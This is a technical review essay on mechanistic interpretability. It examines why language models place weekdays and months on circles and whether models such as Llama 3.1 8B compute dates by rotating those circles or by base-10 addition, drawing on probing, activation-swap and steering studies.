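| Wed | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

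PCA looks for patterns that the table, used as a matrix, stretches without changing their shape. Try a wave that assigns the value cos(2πmk/7) to day k. Multiplying the table by this wave gives each day a weighted sum of all seven values. The days d places before and d places after have the same weight, c_d, and their two cosines add up to 2cos(2πmd/7) times the day's own value. That factor is the same for every day, so the result is the original wave multiplied by

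λₘ = c₀ + 2c₁ cos(2πm/7) + 2c₂ cos(4πm/7) + 2c₃ cos(6πm/7)

The sine wave has the same multiplier, which is why the components come in pairs and each pair makes a circle. The same argument gives Karkada and colleagues their general result that the components of a cyclic concept are its harmonics, and it also shows that the strength of each one comes from the table. For the week, day k sits at

√(2/7) × (√λ₁ cos(2πk/7), √λ₁ sin(2πk/7), √λ₂ cos(4πk/7), √λ₂ sin(4πk/7), √λ₃ cos(6πk/7), √λ₃ sin(6πk/7))

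For the first harmonic, λ₁ = 1 + 0.623 − 0.111 − 0.225 = 1.287. The other two work the same way.

| Harmonic | λ | Radius of the circle | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.287 | 0.61 | 61% |
| Second | 0.483 | 0.37 | 23% |
| Third | 0.355 | 0.32 | 17% |

The top two components are therefore the first harmonic, and a plot of them shows the seven days in calendar order. In the leave-one-day-out test described earlier, a circular probe fitted to six of these days would put the seventh at the correct angle, 0.52 of the way from the center to the circle.

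Increasing each day's entry with itself, on the diagonal of the table, adds the same amount to all three λs. If these entries were 2 instead of 1, the shares would be 45, 29 and 26 per cent, so the calendar circle would still have the largest share, but by a smaller margin. The diagonal matters because the real table for months departs from a smooth curve mainly there.

Calendar order also depends on similarity falling with distance. If days two apart occurred together most often, the largest circle could have Wednesday next to Monday. If every pair of different days had the same entry, the three λs would be equal and the week would be a simplex. For months, Karkada and colleagues found that the entries fall roughly exponentially with the interval. On a cycle with many evenly spaced values, the variance of harmonic m is then proportional to 1/(1 + s²m²), where s is larger when the entries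 fall more slowly. The first harmonic is therefore always the strongest.

### The months in Wikipedia

To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues built the table from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They counted pairs up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight. The block for the months was close to circulant, and the embeddings formed a circle that matched the predicted one. They had to leave "May" out when choosing the principal components, because the word is usually a verb.

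They found much the same shape in Gemma 2 2B, reading the activation at the last token of prompts such as "The month of the year is January". When the prompt was only the word "May", its activation stayed out of place through all the layers. In the full sentence, the distortion faded over successive layers. A word embedding cannot correct this because it has only one vector for both meanings of "May".

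Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the month analysis on a much smaller, 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. To separate the month "May" from other uses of the word, they kept only uses next to a number or another month, which cut its count from 19,115 to 3,129. The interval between two months accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in the table. The first two circles matched the predicted positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 per month, against 0.35 with shuffled labels. The symmetry was only approximate, since the two λs of the first circle, which should have been equal, were 2.17 and 1.59. This made the "circle" an ellipse about 14 per cent narrower one way than the other.

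The weaker harmonics also show up. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted the sparse autoencoder features for days and months in Mistral 7B along three principal components instead of two. The points still formed a ring in the first two components, but they rose and fell along the third. Karkada and colleagues found a similar saddle shape for months in word embeddings. This shape appears when a plot includes both coordinates of the first harmonic but only one of the second harmonic's two.

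The same table of word counts produces both the circle and the extra bending, so the bending can be explained without assuming it is useful. It may still be useful. Modell and colleagues suggest that it lets later linear maps compute more functions of the date.

The evidence for weekdays is less direct, because Karkada and colleagues measured the statistics of months, years and US states but not weekdays, and the week above is an invented example. Real weeks may well break the symmetry, since the weekend differs from the working days. Wikipedia's many articles about the world wars similarly put kinks in the otherwise smooth curve for years.

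There is good evidence from the models themselves, though. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) averaged the activations for each weekday in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. The shortest round trip through the seven averages followed the calendar in every case it checked. It measured distance in the full activation space, so neither a probe nor a projection could have created the order. In one set of Llama prompts, neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart, compared with about 51 degrees for even spacing.

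### Deleting the evidence

Karkada and colleagues found that months still form a circle after the data on how often they appear near one another is removed. They describe the experiment as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they actually edited the co-occurrence table. They set all 144 month–month entries to zero, the value for unrelated words, and left every other entry unchanged. They then trained embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, far fewer than the 25,000 words. The months (again without "May" in the PCA) came out in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the original values of the deleted entries.

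The explanation is that January and February do not need to meet each other if both keep company with "ski". Many words are more common at some times of year than at others, and Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable, the season t. Each word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its frequency varies around its average:

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

Suppose that g is a cosine wave of height 0.5, so that every seasonal word is three times as common at its peak as at its low point. Suppose too that the words have no other connection. Averaging over the year then gives

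P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) × (1 + 0.125 cos(2π(tᵢ − tⱼ)/T))

where T is the length of the year. Two words that peak together occur near each other 12.5 per cent more often than chance, and two that peak six months apart 12.5 per cent less. The result depends only on the gap between the peaks. Translation symmetry, which the first version of the theory had to assume, now follows from the season.

It also explains why the deletion had so little effect. The seasonal pattern gets stronger with more seasonal words, but the deletion always affects the same 144 entries. An embedding with limited dimensions keeps only the strongest patterns in the table, including the seasonal one, and fills in the missing month pairs from the rest of the table.

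A much smaller table, with only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, was also enough to recover the order of the year, even with the month–month entries still at zero. Using the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words did not recover it. The reconstruction also improved as more helper words were added, and it improved faster with seasonal words than with random ones. The seasonal words were chosen by how strongly their vectors aligned with those of the months, which partly explains their success. It is harder to attribute the number words' failure to this selection.

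For weekdays, the hidden variable would presumably be the weekly routine, with words such as "church" and "weekend" in place of "ski" and "beach". Karkada and colleagues did not try the deletion for weekdays.

### Circles from compression, circles from arithmetic

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of model. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text, and trained a small network to compress that record into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. Because the words have to share dimensions, one word's presence affects the reconstruction of others. This interference can help when words tend to occur together, since a chunk that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas". Researchers had mostly treated it as noise.

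With 1,000 dimensions, the network arranged the months in a circle and placed "Christmas" and "summer" beside the months they occur with. PCA on the raw word records, without a network, also produced a month circle.

The circle depended on how tightly the network had to compress the features. In a toy version with twelve cyclically correlated features, it appeared with fewer than six dimensions. From six to ten, the network put features in opposite pairs instead, and with twelve it gave each feature its own direction. The months in Wikipedia text also lost their circle as the network grew. A network that only has to rebuild its input can give every month a separate direction once it has room. In the theory for word embeddings, extra dimensions do not remove the circle, because the embedding has to reproduce the table of co-occurrences, which contains the cyclic pattern.

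Prieto and colleagues also describe circles with a different origin. Networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap round as days do, form circles even when the training data contain no correlations between numbers, because they need sines and cosines for the calculation. Accuracy was still 94 per cent when the researchers kept only the sine and cosine directions in the network's embeddings, and fell to 3 per cent when they removed them.

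They propose telling the two kinds apart by checking whether the arrangement mirrors which features occur together. This test is hard to apply to months in a language model, because word statistics and calendar arithmetic both predict the same order. Seasonal words may be more informative. The network trained on Wikipedia put "Christmas" next to December, and date arithmetic gives no reason to do that. Finding seasonal words in the same places in a language model's month circle would therefore be evidence for word statistics.

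### Beyond the calendar

A symmetry is a change that leaves the table of co-occurrences the same. For months, the change is moving every month forward by the same amount. Storan and colleagues extended the theory to many other symmetries, each with its own set of waves, and tested two of these symmetries.

They first counted which of the 24 major and minor chords occurred near one another in 371 chorales by Bach. The counts stayed roughly the same when they shifted every chord by the same interval, or swapped major with minor by turning the chords upside down. Given this symmetry, the theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor, and the embeddings matched them with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The order round the largest circle was the circle of fifths, in which neighbouring chords are seven piano keys apart, rather than the order of the keys themselves.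 So the symmetry limits which circles are possible, and which of them is largest depends on how often chords occur near one another in the music. Similarly, the largest circle for weekdays follows calendar order only if the co-occurrences in the text favour that order.

The second case was the night sky, where the relevant change is a rotation and the waves are patterns on a sphere. Earlier researchers had found 188 stars and constellations laid out on a sphere inside large language models. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations and also found the predicted higher harmonics in five of seven models. Word counts from four astronomy guides gave a much rougher sphere. Storan and colleagues chose these four from 24 books because their word counts already tracked positions in the sky, so the guides are weaker evidence than the chorales.

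### What a probe should expect to find

We should therefore expect months to form a circle in any model that learns these statistics, and the same is probably true of weekdays. Such models include word embeddings, which do no calendar arithmetic. The statistics may also explain why GPT-2 has the circles even though it is very bad at date problems. Fitting the same circular probe to plain word embeddings would be a useful baseline. If the probe scores as well on them as on a language model's activations at the word "Monday", its score is not evidence that the language model calculates with days.

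The theory gives each word a single vector, and Storan and colleagues note that applying it to a language model's activations depends on an empirical assumption. It predicts where the average activation for Monday lies, but not how much individual prompts vary around that average. Fu and colleagues showed for numbers that this variation can make a strong periodic pattern unreadable by a probe.

Word statistics cannot account for every ring either. David and Fomin found a ring in Gemma-31B that followed the order of a scrambled week given in the prompt, so the model must have built that ring while processing the prompt.

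Later layers may still use a circle that came from word statistics, because training can put an existing pattern to use. Karkada and colleagues expect models to exploit the geometry they inherit. Gupta and colleagues doubt that the space between the days means anything, but they do not treat the weekday circle as spurious. Whether a model calculates with its circle is a separate question, and answering it requires changing the activations, as Feucht and colleagues did when they steered Llama's answers about dates.

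## Does the model use the circle to work out a date?

Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama 3.1 8B works out a date, it does the addition itself in base 10, without the calendar circle. Engels and colleagues had suspected that language models might add by rotating the circle, as small networks trained only on modular addition do. Three days after Friday would then be three-sevenths of a turn further round, and getting from Sunday to Monday would need no special rule. They also showed that changing the circle changes the model's answer.

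### Adding by turning

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number P, then worked out the algorithm from the networks' weights (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*). The networks place each number on a circle and combine the two points into a third, whose angle is the sum of their angles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds by laying lengths end to end.

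The combining step rests on two trigonometric identities. If each number advances the angle by w = 2πk/P, they are

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For Friday plus three days, with P = 7, k = 1 and Monday counted as 0, Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43) and the number three is at (−0.90, 0.43). The cosine of the sum is 0.81 + 0.19 = 1 and the sine is 0.39 − 0.39 = 0, which gives (1, 0), the point for Monday. The calculation never produces 4 + 3 = 7, so no step has to subtract 7. Each term in these sums is a product of one coordinate from each point. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) argues that periodic patterns in a network are not enough to show that it adds this way, and that such a network should also compute these products.

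To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. On a single circle, the correct weekday scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) uses 59 possible answers, and there the neighbours of the correct answer would score 0.99. Nanda's networks use several circles at once, each with its own k, which widens the gap between the correct answer and its closest competitors. With all three of the week's harmonics, the correct day scores 3 in total and every other day scores −0.5.

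This is still the standard example of a fully decoded network. Barez and colleagues describe it as the setting where researchers have most completely tracked a mechanism forming during training. But networks that represent their inputs on circles can add in different ways. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) credits Zhong and colleagues with coining the name "Clock" in 2023 for the method described above, and with finding a different method, the "Pizza", in networks trained on the same task.

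The rotation hypothesis predicts that a circle with period 7 should appear where the language model combines the starting day with the number of days. After that point, the model should no longer distinguish sums that differ by a whole week. Questions that run past Sunday or December should also be no harder for the model than those that don't.

### Writing a new day onto the circle

Engels and colleagues used 49 prompts about weekdays and 144 about months, such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of the month prompts correctly, Mistral 7B answered 125, and GPT-2 answered 10, fewer than the 12 expected from guessing. Neither of the larger models achieved more than trivial accuracy on the same problems written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

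Of Mistral's 18 wrong weekdays, 13 were one day early, and of its 19 wrong months, 17 were one month early. The model could make these errors by rotating slightly too little around the circle, but also by doing ordinary addition and getting a sum that is one too low. Llama's errors follow a different pattern, as all 20 of its wrong weekdays were Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday.

To test whether the circle affects the answer, they edited the activation at the token that names the day or month. They first fitted a circular probe there, which gives the compression W (to five principal components) and the map P (from those five to the circle). Then they replaced the activation with

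h* = h̄ + Wᵀ P⁺ (t − P W h̄)

Here h̄ is the average activation over all the prompts, t is the new day's point on the circle, and P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which converts a point on the circle back into the five components. The edit uses only the new day's label. After the edit, the probe's output is exactly t, and everything else about the token is set to the average.

Averaging out the rest of the activation makes this a stricter test. If the researchers had changed only the circle, other parts of the activation might still have encoded the old day, and later layers might have used those instead.

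They tried each of the six other days in every weekday prompt and each of the eleven other months in every month prompt, which makes 294 and 1,584 edits per layer. They measured success by subtracting the logit of the answer for the new day or month from the logit of the original answer. A logit is the raw score that the model gives to a possible next token. For comparison, they also replaced the whole activation with the one from a real prompt about the new day or month, replaced only its top five principal components, or replaced the whole activation with the average.

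In the early layers, setting the two coordinates on the circle worked almost as well as replacing all 4,096 dimensions of the activation. It usually worked better than replacing the five components alone, presumably because the unchanged dimensions still encoded the old day. The effect was clearest for weekdays. It faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token, so an edit at the original token comes too late.

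At layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference for weekdays was −2.58, which favours the new answer over the old one by odds of about 13 to 1. Engels and colleagues did not report how often the new answer scored highest among all seven days. When they tested points across the plane, the answer depended mainly on the angle, as it should if the days are arranged in a circle.

### A plane that nobody fitted to the days

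A probe trained on the labels might find a plane where the edit works for reasons peculiar to the probe. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the edit in the plane they had found by clustering sparse autoencoder features. They chose this plane without using labels, though they needed labels to fit a circle within it.

The autoencoder came from layer 8 of Mistral. Edits in its plane at that layer gave an average difference of −2.01, a little weaker than the trained probe's −2.58. Two layers earlier the order reversed dramatically:

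| Where the plane came from | Edit at layer 8 | Edit at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Circular probe trained at layer 8 | −2.58 | 0.03 |
| Sparse autoencoder at layer 8 | −2.01 | −2.32 |

The trained probe's plane was useless at layer 6, while the autoencoder's plane worked slightly better there than at the layer where it was found. Neighbouring layers should represent the day in much the same way, because each layer only adds to the stream, so a plane that works at several of them is a better candidate for the one the model uses. The trained probe had to separate the day from whatever else varied among its 49 prompts at layer 8, and its weights may depend heavily on that other variation. Its better score at layer 8 was therefore weak evidence that its plane was closer to the one the model uses.

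### What the edits leave open

These experiments show that the circle is sufficient, or nearly so, at the day token. Given only a position on the circle, with everything else about that token averaged away, the later layers have enough information to shift the answer to the right day. Engels and colleagues did not test removing the circle and leaving the rest, so the model may also represent the day in other forms.

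The edit would probably also work if the days formed a simplex. Projecting a simplex onto the plane of any circular order still leaves each day's point closer to its own corner than to any other, so a later layer could identify the day without using its neighbours. The baselines did not include writing new days onto a circle with a scrambled order, which would have shown whether the calendar order matters.

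More importantly, the edits change an input to the calculation, so they don't show how the model calculates. They would affect a model that rotates the circle, but also one that uses the circle to look up "Friday is number 5" and then adds in some other way. GPT-2, which has the circles but fails both tasks, may do neither.

Engels and colleagues looked for signs of the method at the last token, where the answer appears. The top principal components showed no circle there, so they removed everything in Mistral's layer-25 activations that a linear regression could attribute to the starting day alone or to the number of days alone. The remainder formed a very clear circle, ordered by the answer. They took this as a hint that the late MLP layers use something like the Clock or Pizza algorithm. But the model might well represent the answer on a circle whatever method it used, because word statistics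 favour a circular arrangement. Telling whether the model computes with a circle or only represents the answer on one requires looking at the point where the inputs combine.

### Passing December

Feucht and colleagues looked for that moment in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions such as "What month is six months after August?", covering up to 24 months, 14 days or 48 hours, and also gave the model plain sums such as "6+8=". The model's mistakes already counted against rotation. Number the months from January = 1 and the weekdays from Monday = 1, and add without wrapping, so that six months after August is 14. Accuracy fell with each trip round the cycle:

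| Trips past the end of the cycle | Weekdays | Months | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| One | 88% | 68% | 81% |
| Two | 25% | 31% | 18% |

If the model worked out dates by moving around a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. Part of the drop in accuracy on questions that pass the end of the cycle may reflect longer intervals, since these questions usually have more to add. Restricting the comparison to intervals of up to one cycle partly corrects for this. With that restriction, the model correctly answered all 66 month questions that stayed within the year and 52 of the 78 that passed December. For weekdays, it correctly answered 20 of the 21 questions that stayed within the week and 25 of the 28 that passed its end, which is hardly a difference. The mistakes are therefore decent evidence against the model using a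 circle for months, but only weak evidence against it doing so for weekdays.

### Finding where the inputs meet

To find the calculation itself, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS). Patching a whole activation moves several ingredients at once, so DAS searches for a small subspace that holds just one. It chooses a few perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix R, and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along them:

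h = h_o + R (Rᵀ h_c − Rᵀ h_o)

Here h_o is the activation on the original prompt and h_c is the activation on another prompt. Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts R until the swap changes the answer as the hypothesis predicts. For example, moving the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December.

At the last token in layer 18, just before the MLP, eight directions were enough to swap either the starting day or the number of days. Just after that MLP, eight directions could swap the answer. The percentages below show how often the swap produced the predicted output with the best subspace for each task.

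| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Amount to add, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Plain addition | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

After the MLP, the success rate of swapping the starting month fell by about 80 points. The model had apparently combined the inputs by then, and it did so at the same place for calendar questions and ordinary sums.

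DAS is a powerful optimiser, and its test scores for weekdays are somewhat suspect. The model answered only 70 of the 98 weekday prompts correctly, and these make 4,900 ordered pairs. Feucht and colleagues drew 4,096 pairs from them and held out 512 for testing, so nearly every test pair combined prompts already used to train R. The scores are adequate evidence of where the calculation happens, but not of what form it takes.

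A circular probe can test whether the model represents days and months as a circle. At the token for the day or month, the probes found a circle throughout the layers, but at the last token they could not reliably find one for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after DAS could swap the answer. If the model rotated the calendar circle at layer 18, a circle for the answer should have been present at that layer.

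This failure alone does not rule out a circle at layer 18. The probes read only the top five principal components and could have missed a circle obscured by the effects of the two inputs. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues had to remove those effects before they could see a circle for the answer. Better evidence comes from moving activations between calendar questions and sums.

### Fourteen, then February

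After layer 18 on the prompt "What month is six months after August?", the model should represent February if it has rotated around the calendar circle, or 14 if it has simply added 8 and 6. To find out which it does, Feucht and colleagues moved the contents of the answer subspaces between month prompts and addition prompts. They used the month and addition subspaces together, and had trained neither for this swap.

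In one direction, they took the activation from "6+8=" and put it into a question about months. The model then tended to answer February, whatever the question was. For months, the swap succeeded about as often as the unedited model answers such questions correctly, and it succeeded at least 40 per cent of the time on each of the three calendar tasks.

They also did the reverse, putting the activation from "six months after August" into a sum. In over 60 per cent of cases, the model answered 14 or sometimes 114. The extra hundred may appear because calendar sums are small, so the model never has to specify a hundreds digit for them. The swap never raised the probability of a month.

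This second swap also gives different results for questions that share an answer. Two months after January and three months after December are both March, but the first produced 3 and the second 15. A twelve-month circle, and each of its harmonics, would place 3 and 15 at the same point, so the value Llama holds at layer 18 has not yet been reduced modulo 12.

The swap also helps to explain the model's mistakes. Llama answered some month questions wrongly, such as which month is twenty months after October. Moving the activation from these questions into a sum still revealed the correct total (30 in the October example) in 63 per cent of cases. Llama had often added correctly but then failed to convert the total into a month.

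The results for weekdays are less clear. The swaps worked consistently only if Monday counted as 5 rather than 1, and Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers the days of the week. English speakers agree that August is month 8 but have no agreed number for Monday.

### Steering with circles of ten

Feucht and colleagues then asked how the model represents the total. They applied the Fourier probes they had trained on plain sums to calendar questions. The activations at layer 18 formed circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 for months, weekdays and hours.

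*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a companion article from Goodfire, the interpretability company that employs several members of the team, breaks 6 + 8 into a separate modular addition on each circle. On the circle of period 2, both numbers are at 0, and so is their sum. On the circle of period 5, 6 is at 1 and 8 is at 3, so the sum is at 4. On the circle of period 10, 6 and 8 add to 14, which wraps around to 4.

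These three circles determine only the last digit, so the model needs one of the longer periods, such as 20, to distinguish February (14) from April (4). The short periods still help separate neighbouring numbers, which are only 3.6 degrees apart on a circle of period 100 but on opposite sides of a circle of period 2.

To test whether the model uses these circles, Feucht and colleagues changed them. For each period T, the procedure was:

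1. **Read the current point.** The probe gives an estimated sine ŝ and cosine ĉ, whose distance from the centre is r = √(ŝ² + ĉ²).
2. **Choose the new angle.** For a target total n′, the angle is 2πn′/T.
3. **Move the point.** They changed the activation along the probe's two directions until the point lay at the new angle and at a distance of α × r.

In "four months after March", the total is 3 + 4 = 7. Steering the total to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On the circle of period 10, this rotates the point from 252 to 216 degrees.

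Feucht and colleagues used α = 10, whereas α = 1 would have kept the point at its natural distance from the centre. Averaged over all prompts, steering moved the probability to the intended answer in each of the four tasks, although they had trained the probes only on sums. The results varied a great deal between prompts. In the months task, steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

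The tenfold enlargement puts the activation well outside the range that the model normally produces. The result therefore shows that these directions can control the answer, but not that they do so unaided at their ordinary size. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the Fourier features at layer 18 do not fully override what later layers do, and Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The swaps between prompts are more persuasive on this point because they used activations of natural size.

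The steering results may explain part of the weekday puzzle. Steering worked best when Saturday counted as 0. This numbering seems to conflict with Monday = 5, but the two could be the same numbering with the tens digit missing. If Monday is 5, the totals 10 to 16 run from Saturday to Friday. The periods used to steer weekdays (2, 5 and 10) all divide 10, so they cannot distinguish 10 to 16 from 0 to 6.

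### Twenty-eight neurons

The MLP at layer 18 contains a small group of neurons that do most of the adding. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons whose output lay mostly in the subspace for the answer to plain sums. Using a cut-off chosen by eye, they found 28, about 0.2 per cent of the total. The same cut-off gave 15 neurons for weekdays and 16 for months, all among the 28.

They then set the 28 neurons to zero and, in a separate test, all the other neurons in that MLP. The figures for the three calendar tasks cover intervals of up to one cycle.

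| Task | Unedited | Only the 28 active | The 28 set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Plain addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons are nearly sufficient for this layer's contribution. Without them, the model still does much better than guessing, so other components also contribute. In plain addition, keeping only these 28 caused errors mostly when both numbers were large, which suggests that the cut-off missed some neurons with long periods.

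The neurons fall into groups by period. For example, neurons in the period-5 group respond in a pattern that repeats every five totals, and they write to the period-5 circle. Their outputs add up to a vector that points roughly at the right position. Two neurons distinguish odd totals from even ones. When Feucht and colleagues set only those two to zero, probability shifted from the correct month to its neighbours.

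Each neuron takes two readings of the activation and multiplies them:

output = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h) × d

where g, u and d are the neuron's own weight vectors and SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs. In about 17 of the 28, one reading depends mainly on the starting point and the other on the amount to add. One period-5 neuron, on questions about hours, has a first reading that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five and a second that responds when the number of hours is one more than a multiple of five.

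The rotation identities require products of this kind. Llama may therefore use the method that Nanda and colleagues found in small networks after all, but with the circles of decimal arithmetic instead of those of the calendar. Feucht and colleagues show that the neurons' outputs sum to the correct angle, but they do not match individual neurons to terms in the identities.

### A circle at each end

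The two studies' results can be reconciled because the researchers edited different places in the model. Engels and colleagues changed the day at its own token, in the layers before the model copies it elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues changed the total at the last token, after layer 18. If Llama reads "August" from the calendar circle, converts it to 8, adds 6 and converts 14 to February, then moving August around the circle will change the answer even though the model doesn't add by rotating the circle. One circle can hold the input and another can hold the output from about layer 22 onward, with a decimal sum in between.

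On this account, the ring of answers that Engels and colleagues found in layer 25 of Mistral could be the form the answer takes once the model has computed it, rather than a trace of the calculation. This interpretation extrapolates from Llama 3.1 8B to a different model, and nobody has tested it in Mistral.

It is also unclear how the model turns August into 8, or 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse the second conversion, where the model makes many of its mistakes. Calendar order would be convenient for the first, but a lookup table with a separate entry for each weekday or month would work just as well.

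Goodfire suggests that a model has reason to reuse machinery because it has a limited number of parameters. That seems plausible, since sums are common in text and a model that can already add only has to learn the conversions. A small network trained only on modular addition has no existing machinery to reuse.

### Beyond one model

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, studied a related problem in seven models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. They used analogies as prompts. For example, if a conference runs between January and March, and the same length of time separates May from a later month, that month is July. The model has to infer the interval because the prompt doesn't state it, as "two months after May" does.

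They ran every combination of the three months and used averages to split the last token's activation into parts. Some parts depend on a single month, others on a pair, and the remainder on all three. The part for the pair January and March, for example, is the average activation over every third month, minus the overall average and the separate effects of January and March.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the pair term for the first two months corresponded to the interval between them, and removing it hurt accuracy most at around layers 15 to 17. At layer 18 the three-way term corresponded to the answer, and from that layer on accuracy depended on it instead. When Arora and colleagues removed the pair term at layer 15, the three-way term did not appear at layer 18 as it normally did. The other two pair terms were also clearly organised by interval, but removing them had little effect.

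The same shift from interval to answer occurred in all seven models, although it was spread over more layers in the Gemma models. When the researchers removed the interval from a question about months, substituting one from a question about clock hours generally restored part of the lost accuracy. Both results fit a mechanism shared by several calendar concepts. Arora and colleagues point out that layer 18 contains Feucht's neurons.

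These results do not show that the shared mechanism works in base 10. The Fourier analysis used only waves that fit the cycle being studied, such as twelve months, so it could not have detected a period of 10. The result at layer 18 is, if anything, slight evidence against a decimal total, because the measure is highest when the activation depends only on the final month, and an activation that distinguished 2 from 14 would score lower. An analogy may require a different calculation from a question that states the interval, or the model may finish the conversion sooner.

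The base-10 account rests on one 8-billion-parameter model and on questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions such as "four months before July" or ask how many months separate two dates. Tokenisation could also matter, since Llama has a single token for 14 but Mistral splits it into 1 and 4, which might make a shared total harder to build in one step. Larger models, which handle long intervals better, might have learned to wrap directly.

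The swap that separated 3 from 15 would be a good first test for any of them. If moving the activations for "two months after January" and "three months after December" into a plain sum gives the same number at every layer, the model has probably wrapped the total as it added, as a rotation would. If the swap gives 3 and 15, the model has added first and converted the total to a month afterwards.

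## Can a probe read a date from a direction the model does not use?

Engels et al. and Feucht et al. changed a model's answers by moving activations along directions that probes had found. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, report a case in which a probe's directions hardly seem to matter. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" A circular probe read the day of the year almost perfectly from the model's activations, yet accuracy barely changed when they removed the two directions it used. They conclude that the model computes durations in a part of the activation perpendicular to those directions. A probe can certainly read a date from directions that the model doesn't use, but their evidence about where the model computes durations is much weaker.

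### Removing the date and removing the answer

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and its activations have 2,304 entries. Fadnavis and colleagues used ten templates to write prompts about each of the 365 dates, and fitted a linear probe to the cosine and sine of the date's angle on a yearly circle. At layer 1, the model's second layer, the probe's R² was 0.98 on held-out prompts. They then used DAS on the duration questions to find four directions at the same layer. They removed the probe's directions and the DAS directions separately, by projection, and asked the questions again each time.

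Without edits, the model answered 42 per cent of the questions correctly. Removing the probe's directions lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, or about two questions in 332. Removing the four DAS directions lowered accuracy to 0, and removing two directions found in a separate search lowered it to 4 per cent. Removing four random directions lowered accuracy by 0.04 percentage points on average.

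Removing DAS directions did about as much damage in three other models. Accuracy fell from 44 per cent to 0 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from 51 to 0 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 51 to 6 in Gemma 2 9B. For these models, the study reports the effects of removing DAS and random directions but not the probe's, so the results replicate only the DAS half of the contrast.

The full comparison covers two other tasks in Gemma 2 2B. In single-digit addition, removing the DAS directions cut accuracy from 100 to 32 per cent, while removing the probe's directions had no effect. In questions about moving along a number line, removing the DAS directions cut accuracy from 20 per cent to 0, while removing the probe's directions raised it by 6 points. Both probes had an R² of 1, but a probe with 2,304 weights can fit any labels on so few prompts (25 for addition and 60 for the number line).

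### A date in an untrained network

A probe can read a date from an untrained network, which has not learned to use it. Fadnavis and colleagues fitted their probe to copies of Pythia 1.4B saved at different stages of training. R² was already 0.956 at step 0, when all the weights were still random, and had risen only to 0.998 by the end of training.

An untrained network still gives each word its own random vector, so prompts about March produce different activations from prompts about June. Suppose a probe can recover only the name of the month, and always guesses the middle of it. With twelve equal months, each covering 30 degrees of the circle, it would score

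R² = (sin(π/12) / (π/12))² = 0.977.

The month's name alone is therefore more than enough to explain the untrained network's score. Cross-validation could not reveal this because the researchers put all twelve months in every fold. Holding out whole months from training would have been a better test.

They also measured how closely the similarity between dates followed a yearly cycle. This "circularness" was 0.002 in the untrained network and 0.063 in the trained one, where a shuffled baseline averaged 0.012. The probe had therefore read a circle from the untrained network's activations, which showed no sign of one, just as a circular probe can read a circle from weekdays arranged as a simplex.

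### What an angle of 88 degrees means

To compare the probe with the DAS subspace, Fadnavis and colleagues use principal angles. The smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other is the first principal angle. Each later one is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. If the rows of U_P and U_M are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the angles are

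θᵢ = arccos σᵢ(U_P U_Mᵀ),

where σᵢ is the i-th singular value. They call the average the readout–mediator angle, "mediator" being their term for the DAS subspace. It would be 0 degrees if the probe's plane lay inside the DAS subspace and 90 if the two were perpendicular. They measured about 88.

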